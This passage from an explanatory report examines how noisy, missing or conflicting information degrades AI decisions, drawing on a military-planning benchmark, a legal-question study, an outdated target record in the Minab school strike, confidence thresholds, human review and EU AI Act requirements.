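The total divided by 10 gives a decision-quality score between 0 and 1. A program deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences to imitate missing intelligence, leaving the same gaps for every model. To imitate contradictory intelligence, it replaced the same shares of the tactical data with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources.

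Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, scored 0.84 on the complete scenarios, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Conflicting reports lowered its score more, to 0.48 at the 40% level. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that can run on a laptop, fell from 0.17 to 0.06 at that level.

Li and colleagues also read the plans and found that models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification when information was missing. Given troop numbers but not the terrain or the position of civilians, models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one arbitrarily and ignore the other. The paper includes no counts of how often any of this happened.

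### Why the scores fell

Part of the drop in scores was unavoidable. The paper describes no change to the rubric after the program deleted facts. If a deleted sentence contained the only mention of a priority target, no reader could identify that target, but the model still lost points. Having military officers plan from the same incomplete texts would have shown how much of the drop comes from the models. Miller and colleagues used human scores this way to measure how much harder Reddit posts were than Wikipedia passages.

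The rubric also gives no credit for asking a question or declining to answer, and the published example instructs the model to draft a detailed plan. A model that follows this instruction will write a plan even if it would have asked a question in an open conversation. The results are therefore good evidence that plans get worse when facts are missing, but weak evidence about whether these models detect when they have too little information.

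The paper also gives two different descriptions of the test with conflicting reports. In one, the program adds these reports to the original data, and in the other, it replaces the original data with them. If the program removed the true report, the remaining text may contain no visible conflict about that fact. A low score would then show only that false information leads to bad plans.

GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the plans and were also among the models tested. They may have favored plans like their own, which makes the ranking less trustworthy. A constant preference would not explain why one model scored lower on the incomplete version than on the complete one. In a check on 27 scenarios, the three judges matched human experts 85% to 93% of the time, but the check covered only whether plans broke the laws of war, not the 10-point planning score.

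### Did the models recognize the battles?

A model that remembers a battle from its training data could fill in the deleted facts, and so look more robust than it would be in a new war. Li and colleagues replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A" and screened the scenarios in two steps. They gave models the beginning of a scenario and checked whether the continuation closely matched the historical record. For the open models, they then used a method that Weijia Shi and colleagues published in 2023. It takes the set E of tokens that the model considered least likely and averages their log probabilities:

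M = (1/|E|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), over the tokens tᵢ in E

A text that the model has never seen usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probabilities. If even the least likely tokens have fairly high probabilities, the model may have seen the text in training. Li and colleagues discarded every scenario that failed either check, though they do not report how many. The three closed models went through only the first check because the second requires detailed token probabilities, which companies don't release for these models.

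Both checks look for memorized text, so they can miss a model that learned about a battle from other accounts and recognizes it from the facts. The pattern of refusals suggests that this happened. The closed models refused the scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused those from the former Soviet Union, which Li and colleagues describe as equally violent. They attribute the difference to company policies on sensitive politics. If they are right, the closed models could identify the conflict without the names.

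### Different plans from the same text

*WARBENCH* reports no resampling baseline, and an older study shows why free-form plans need one. In October 2024, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to recommend a course of action to the US president. Each answered the same text 20 times at temperature 1, which gives 190 pairs of answers. The inconsistency score is the average

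I = (1/190) × Σ [1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ)], over all pairs of answers aᵢ and aⱼ

B is a version of BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their meaning in context. Identical texts get an inconsistency score of 0, and unrelated texts get about 1. To interpret intermediate scores, the researchers had a model alter ordinary answers to general questions. Substituting synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping similar words 0.37. The researchers therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differ in meaning, and all five models gave answers that reached this threshold.

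A pair of recommendations can have a high score and still partly agree. In one published pair from GPT-4, with a score of 0.73, both answers propose going to the United Nations and holding talks with the other side. But one withdraws a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other speeds up the delivery of automated defenses and lets crews use flares against approaching boats. The president would get noticeably different advice, but the score can't show which differences matter.

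The study also tested small changes in wording. The researchers wrote two equivalent alternatives for every point in the scenario and combined them at random into 20 prompts. They ran four OpenAI models at temperature 0, so that most of the variation would come from the wording. The answers still differed more than answers with the same meaning should. For three of the models, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as random sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and for GPT-4 it caused less. In all four models, identical prompts at the default temperature of 1 produced more inconsistency than rewording did.

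Rewording therefore made the advice less consistent, but ordinary randomness had a larger effect. Shrivastava and colleagues did not report reruns of identical prompts at temperature 0, so some of the effect of rewording may come from the small variation that Faghih and colleagues found at that setting. In another test, Shrivastava and colleagues changed the crisis, the adviser's role or the country making the decision, and expected the advice to stay the same. The advice was less consistent in this test, but a good adviser might well recommend something different in a different crisis.

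All these models are now old, but the study still helps interpret newer tests. Random variation largely averages out over 136 scenarios, so it can't explain Opus 4.6's fall from 0.84 to 0.52, though it could easily explain the fall from 0.84 to 0.82. A commander who asks once gets a single plan rather than the average, so a test should also report how much the plans vary for each scenario.

### Legal claims written without a lawyer

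People who go to court without a lawyer often leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Andrew Lou and David Shin of Yale Law School report that 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer. In state courts, the share is about three quarters. In a survey, court officials complained of submissions that omit important facts or bury them in a long story.

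Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on how well models can help people without lawyers, because an expert has already selected the relevant facts, put them in order and stated the legal question. The lower bound, which is how well models perform on what people write for themselves, is what matters for access to justice. Training models to do well on benchmarks could raise the upper bound without raising the lower one, and people with lawyers would then gain the most.

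The argument is convincing for two versions of the same dispute. It is less convincing for an overall benchmark score, because law exams contain difficult questions and many tenants and workers have simpler ones. A model could score 60% on an exam and still answer more than 60% of ordinary eviction questions correctly. A model can also ask for missing facts, as a lawyer does in a first interview, and a single exam question doesn't test this.

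The experiment used 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams, and three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. One distortion added typing errors at nominal rates of one in every two, three or four words. The other added irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery, either in blocks of 10 or 30 before and after the question, or in pairs between the sentences of the question and between the answer choices.

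The models' accuracy generally fell under both distortions, and their ranking changed. The paper shows the accuracies only in charts and gives no margins of error. With 100 questions, the test can reliably detect only drops of roughly 10 points or more, so the changes in ranking may be due to chance. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point for discussion.

The typing errors were also more frequent than labelled. The published example for "every four words" has errors in 32 of its 71 words (45%). Two of these errors turn "on demand of Katrina" into "no demand fo Katrina", and changing "on" to "no" could alter a fact in the case.

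Neither distortion removes a fact, although omissions are central to the argument. The scoring counted only correct answers, so a model that declined to answer scored the same as one that was confidently wrong. Lou and Shin accept that declining would be better and leave it to later work. They cite *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 study by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining unanswerable questions. *WARBENCH* doesn't show whether this holds for military plans, because Li and colleagues reported the effect of extended reasoning, an average gain of 0.02 in decision quality, only for complete scenarios.

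Lou and Shin also describe an earlier experiment that could provide better test material. Lay people and lawyers used a mock court website to write claims based on the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, generally rated the lay versions lower. A tester could give a model both versions of each claim. If the lay version lacks a decisive fact, the model should get credit for asking about it, and the tester can supply the answer from the shared facts.

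### An outdated record: the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other reports give slightly different figures. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was to blame. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26. The known details therefore come from press accounts that rely largely on unnamed officials.

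*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that US intelligence had recorded the school's site in Iran as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and wrote a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The satellite images were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

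A record can wrongly describe a school as a naval facility without containing any spelling errors. A paired test that compares versions with and without typing errors would treat "naval facility" as correct in both, so a model that repeated the mistake every time would look completely robust.

US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to help prepare the strikes. Some staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In a statement quoted in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. These accounts could both be true, because software can work as designed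 and still lack a check that its users assume it makes. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude, but nobody has publicly established whether a language model handled the entry for the school. The strike is evidence of the harm an outdated record can do, and it suggests cases that a test should include, but it can't be counted as a measured failure of a language model.

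| What the model receives | Right response |
|---|---|
| "Naval facility", with images from seven years ago | Warn that the images are old, and ask for new ones |
| "Naval facility", plus a later remark that the site has changed | Report the conflict, and ask someone to check the site |
| "Naval facility", with no date | Ask when someone last checked the site |

Probasco and colleagues advised commanders in 2024 to ask how often the data behind such systems are updated. Suppose that 1% of the sites in a database change their use each year and nobody updates the entries. After t years, the share of entries still correct would be 0.99ᵗ. After seven years, about 68 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong, and without dates or newer reports, a model could not tell which ones to question.

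## Whether corrections, confidence thresholds and human review help

When the text itself is noisy, a clinic can correct messages before the model reads them, train the model on noisy text, let the model act alone only when its confidence is high, and have staff check the remaining cases. It has fewer options when information is missing, because correcting a record's spelling can't supply a date that nobody wrote down.

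### Correcting the text first

A corrector changes the input rather than the model, so a clinic can add one even to a commercial model. Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025) tested whether correction is worthwhile in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*. They treated notes on 35,774 intensive care patients in Boston as free of errors, then damaged 5% to 20% of the words by removing spaces and inserting misspellings generated by Mixtral, an open language model. They also had Mixtral correct real notes on 6,336 residents of Australian aged care homes. They then had simple classifiers, not language models, use the hospital notes to predict deaths and the aged-care notes to predict depression and falls.

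The hospital classifiers were mostly robust to error rates below 10% but performed worse from 10% upward. Sarwar and colleagues call the decline significant in their conclusion but say elsewhere that it is not substantial. About 7.5% of words in the aged-care notes contained errors. Mixtral lowered that to 3.4% in a sample of 136 notes, but correcting the notes changed the classifiers' ROC AUC by only 0.002 to 0.004.

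These results don't show that 10% is a safe limit for a language model that gives advice. The classifiers combined many notes on each person, so a word misspelled in one note could appear correctly in another, while a patient's message may give the time of the last chest pain only once. Sarwar and colleagues also trained the classifiers on notes with the same level of errors as the test notes, whereas a model that meets unexpected noise would not have had that training. Error rates in the aged-care notes also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so many notes were well above 10%.

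Mixtral also flagged correct words as errors, including "perianal" and "ADL" (activities of daily living). In one note it reported the misspelling "angly" where the text said "angry". It marked every word correctly in 45% of the sampled notes and made a single mistake in another 17%. The abstract gives 63% for correct detection, close to the sum of these two figures.

A corrector is most likely to damage rare words, because it weighs how common each candidate is. For a typed word t, the probability that the writer meant the word w is

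P(w | t) ∝ P(t | w) × P(w)

A spelling corrector could change "I took soma for my back pain" to "I took some for my back pain", removing the brand name of a muscle relaxant. If "some" is 10,000 times as common as the drug name, and people mistype "some" as "soma" once in 1,000 times, the odds favor "some" by 10 to 1. The corrected sentence reads naturally, but a model that checks for dangerous drug combinations never receives the drug's name. Considering the surrounding words may not help, since both words fit. A list of protected drug names would prevent this change, and keeping the original text next to the corrected version would let a reader notice other mistaken corrections.

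Whether correction helps overall depends on how noisy the text is. Suppose a corrector fixes half of all errors but wrongly changes one correct word in 200. In 10,000 words with 750 errors, it fixes 375 and adds about 46. If only 100 words are wrong, it fixes 50 and adds about 50, and the new errors are harder to spot because they are real words. This may partly explain why the spellchecker and the rewriting prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried on misspelled questions sometimes lowered accuracy.

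### Training on noisy text

Belinkov and Bisk found that training a translation system on synthetic errors did little to help it with natural ones. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got better results by also deleting and inserting letters, which the earlier synthetic errors had not included. They added one random error to about 40% of the training words and tested the system on real misspellings. With errors in 39% of the words, the German system's BLEU score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, compared with 34.2 on clean text. The German system therefore recovered half of the points it had lost to misspellings, while the Czech system recovered only a fifth. Without deletions in training, the German score was 15.0.

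Training on noise helped much less at realistic error rates. With 2.4% of German words misspelled, the gain was 0.2 points. Training on noise also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where the difficulty comes more from slang, new words and names than from spelling.

Training helps mainly with the kinds of noise it covers. In *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) tested BERT on travel requests. Abbreviations lowered its accuracy at recognizing the request from 96.0% to 86.5%, and training with abbreviations generated by a program raised it only to 88.9%. The generated abbreviations included just 40% of those in the test. A hospital with its own shorthand would probably have the same problem unless it trained the model on its notes.

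The more recent *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, October 2026) audits two decision models, which take a message and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One is Laya, which anyone can download and retrain, and the other is Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe. The sole author, Pedro Carvalho Brom, works in the mathematics department of the Federal Institute of Brasília, not for either developer.

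Brom trained Laya on voice-assistant commands and added noise to half of them. On noisy Portuguese commands, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, closing about half the gap to the 96.4% on clean text. In English the gain was 0.8 points. Accuracy on clean text did not fall in either language, so adding noise in training looks worthwhile for an organization that is fine-tuning a model anyway. But the training and test noise seem to come from the same programs, so the gain on real messages could be smaller.

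### Acting only above a confidence threshold

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and a clinic can let the model act alone only when the score is above a threshold. This works as intended only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 98% are right about 98% of the time. Calibration describes groups of answers, so it does not guarantee that any single answer is right.

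Suppose a model answers 700 messages with 98% confidence and another 300 with 80% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 686 answers in the first group and 240 in the second are right. A clinic that wants at least 95% accuracy among automatic decisions can set the threshold at 90% and send the 300 less certain cases to staff. Then the messages become noisier. The model still answers 680 of them with 98% confidence, but only 639 of those answers (94%) are right, so the clinic misses its target even though the threshold and the stated confidence have not changed.

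The right threshold depends on the cost of mistakes. If a wrong automatic decision costs Cₑ and a human review costs Cᵣ, acting on an answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p)Cₑ. The model should act alone when this is below Cᵣ, which means when

p > 1 − Cᵣ / Cₑ

The confidence threshold is 0.99 if a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a review, and 0.90 if it is 10 times as bad.

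A clinic that instead starts from an accuracy target, such as 95%, has to estimate the threshold from labeled cases. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold that reaches 95% accuracy in the sample. The true accuracy at that threshold will be close to 95%, so it will often be below the target. Brom counted a method as failing if the thresholds it chose had true accuracy below the target in clearly more than 5% of repeated samples. This method failed in 147 of 190 evaluations.

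A stricter method, called Learn then Test, failed in none of them. It starts with the highest threshold it can test and moves down only while a statistical test still supports the target accuracy. Even with no errors, it needs 59 accepted cases to support a target of 95%, because a model with exactly 95% accuracy would have just under a 5% chance of getting 59 in a row right. For a target of 99%, it needs 299.

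Both methods assume that future messages resemble the sample. Brom tested this assumption by choosing thresholds on clean commands and applying them to noisy ones. The noisy commands were in lowercase without punctuation, with missing accents, swapped words, and typing errors in 10% of the words. The last two columns show how often thresholds missed the 95% target when they were chosen from 1,000 calibration samples with a rule somewhat less strict than Learn then Test.

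| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Target missed, clean | Target missed, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Laya, English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

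Brom writes that every system met the target on clean text, but the paper's table shows an 18% failure rate for the original Laya in Portuguese. The other five systems show a clear contrast between clean and noisy text.

Most of the fine-tuned Laya's decisions on noisy text were correct, despite its failure rate of 100%. The model was so accurate on clean text that the threshold let almost everything through, about 999 of 1,000 commands in a related Portuguese test. Its accuracy on noisy text was 93.9%, so it probably missed the target by only about a point. A threshold that left a larger margin above the target might still have met it under the same noise. The clinic therefore needs to know how far the accuracy of its automatic decisions exceeds the target on clean text, and whether noise lowers accuracy by more than that.

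A change of language had a similar effect. With a threshold chosen in English, Jev reached the 95% target in only 8 of 51 other language versions, even though its average calibration error stayed low. These are small, specialized models sorting short commands, so the exact figures don't apply to a large language model triaging patients. Such a model probably also needs recalibrating on noisy text, since the French study of six language models found that noise could make their probability estimates worse.

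Brom separately reports a search for worst-case typing errors. For 200 commands in each language, a program tried many errors and added them one at a time, each time keeping the one that most lowered Laya's confidence in its original answer. In Portuguese, one such adversarial error changed the fine-tuned model's decision in 27.5% of commands, and three changed it in 77.5%. These percentages don't describe ordinary typing; random errors in 10% of the words lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.9 points.

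High confidence in the clean version did not protect an answer from this search, since the decisions that changed had a median confidence of 99.99% beforehand. But a threshold applies to the message that arrives, and in the paper's three examples the model was less confident in its new, wrong answer. Its confidence was 33% when it mistook a weather request containing "open temprature" for a request for music, and 90% and 92% in the other two. A threshold of 95% would have sent all three to a person, but three examples are too few to show how often that would happen.

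No confidence threshold can catch a transcription error such as "two days" for "two hours", because the message is still clear and plausible. To include this risk in the calibration, a clinic has to label its sample with the right action for the patient, not the right response to the transcript.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

In Brom's results, Jev made 53 errors in 1,000 clean Portuguese commands. If a person took over the roughly 100 commands with the lowest confidence and decided all of them correctly, 32 errors would disappear, about one for every three reviews. Reviewing another 100 would remove about one error for every six reviews. Four errors had a stated probability of 1.00, so they would never reach the reviewer.

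Real reviewers miss errors, especially when the text reads well. In the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, the doctors who had dictated the notes missed about half of the clinically significant errors that the transcriptionist had left. If Jev's reviewers also caught only half of the errors sent to them, 37 errors would remain instead of 21, and each correction would take about six reviews instead of three.

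That comparison is rough, because checking a model's recommendation is a different task from checking a dictated note, and may well be harder. A fluent summary of a faulty transcript has no misspellings for the reviewer to notice, and automation bias makes people less likely to look for errors. Medical students' advice shifted after they read AI-written summaries, which suggests that people can follow an incomplete text just as models do.

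The value of human review therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. A nurse who gets only the recommendation "same-day assessment" can check whether it sounds reasonable, but needs the original message or recording to discover that the patient said "two hours". Similarly, if the reviewer doing the quotation check for medical notes compares the note only with the transcript, they cannot check whether the transcript matches what was said.

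A clinic can measure its own reviewers by mixing past cases with known right answers into their normal work. Some should contain a fluent but wrong output caused by noise, and others a correct output. The clinic counts how many wrong outputs the reviewers fix and how many correct ones they make wrong. It can also test whether seeing the original input is worth the extra time by showing half of the reviewers both the input and the output, and the other half only the output.

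### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some of this work for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people. A patient's typing errors seem to fit that description. A separate paragraph on security covers attacks such as adversarial inputs, so a developer can't meet both duties with one kind of test.

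The article sets no maximum error rate. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article does not require the accuracy figure to come from tests on noisy text, so buyers would need to ask whether it does.

These duties do not apply yet. They take effect on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as insurance risk assessment and the administration of justice, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The original date for the first group was August 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute difficulties in implementing the Act to late technical standards and slow preparation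 by national authorities.

The new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. Once the standards are published, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Legal 500 adds that a system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. Some decision-support tools could therefore stay in use for years without having to meet Article 15.

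Organizations that use high-risk systems will have to make sure the people overseeing those systems are competent, according to Mondaq. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027.

### What a test report should contain

*Article 15*, an interpretation of the provision by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests that providers document error rates and limits and keep reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The interpretation is not part of the law. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, found no unified metrics or benchmarks for noisy input, so a deployer has to define its own. A useful report for the clinic would cover the following.

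| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, corrector and speech software, with all instructions and settings |
| Test cases | Source, dates, patient groups, and who decided the right answers |
| Noise | Source, measured error rate, and spread across messages, with searched errors reported separately |
| Decisions | Accuracy on clean and noisy text, flips above the resampling baseline, and missed emergencies, with margins of error |
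| Groups | The same results for urgent cases, second-language writers and each site |
| Missing or conflicting facts | How often the system asks a useful question, and how often it asks needlessly |
| Correction | Errors fixed, errors added, and every change to a drug, dose, time or negation |
| Threshold | Target, method, number of accepted cases, accuracy among them on noisy text, and share sent to staff |
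| Human review | Share of planted errors caught, correct outputs spoiled, and what reviewers could see |
| Monitoring | How many automatic decisions staff check, and what triggers a new test |

Even a small update can change a model's decisions. When Brom gave Jev 1.13 and its successor, 1.14, the same Portuguese commands, 1.4% of the decisions differed. Some of that may be ordinary variation, since Jev did not always give the same decision when Brom repeated a question. A clinic that reruns a fixed set of messages after every update can compare the changes due to the update with this ordinary variation.

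Checking only the cases that go to staff would miss confident errors, so the clinic also needs to check a random sample of the automatic decisions. Brom checked 5% of automatic decisions in tests with data that changed over time. For a clinic with 700 automatic decisions a month, that would be 35 cases. Even if all 35 were right, the true accuracy could be as low as 92%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a target of 95% accuracy would take two months without an error, provided the messages had not changed in the meantime.
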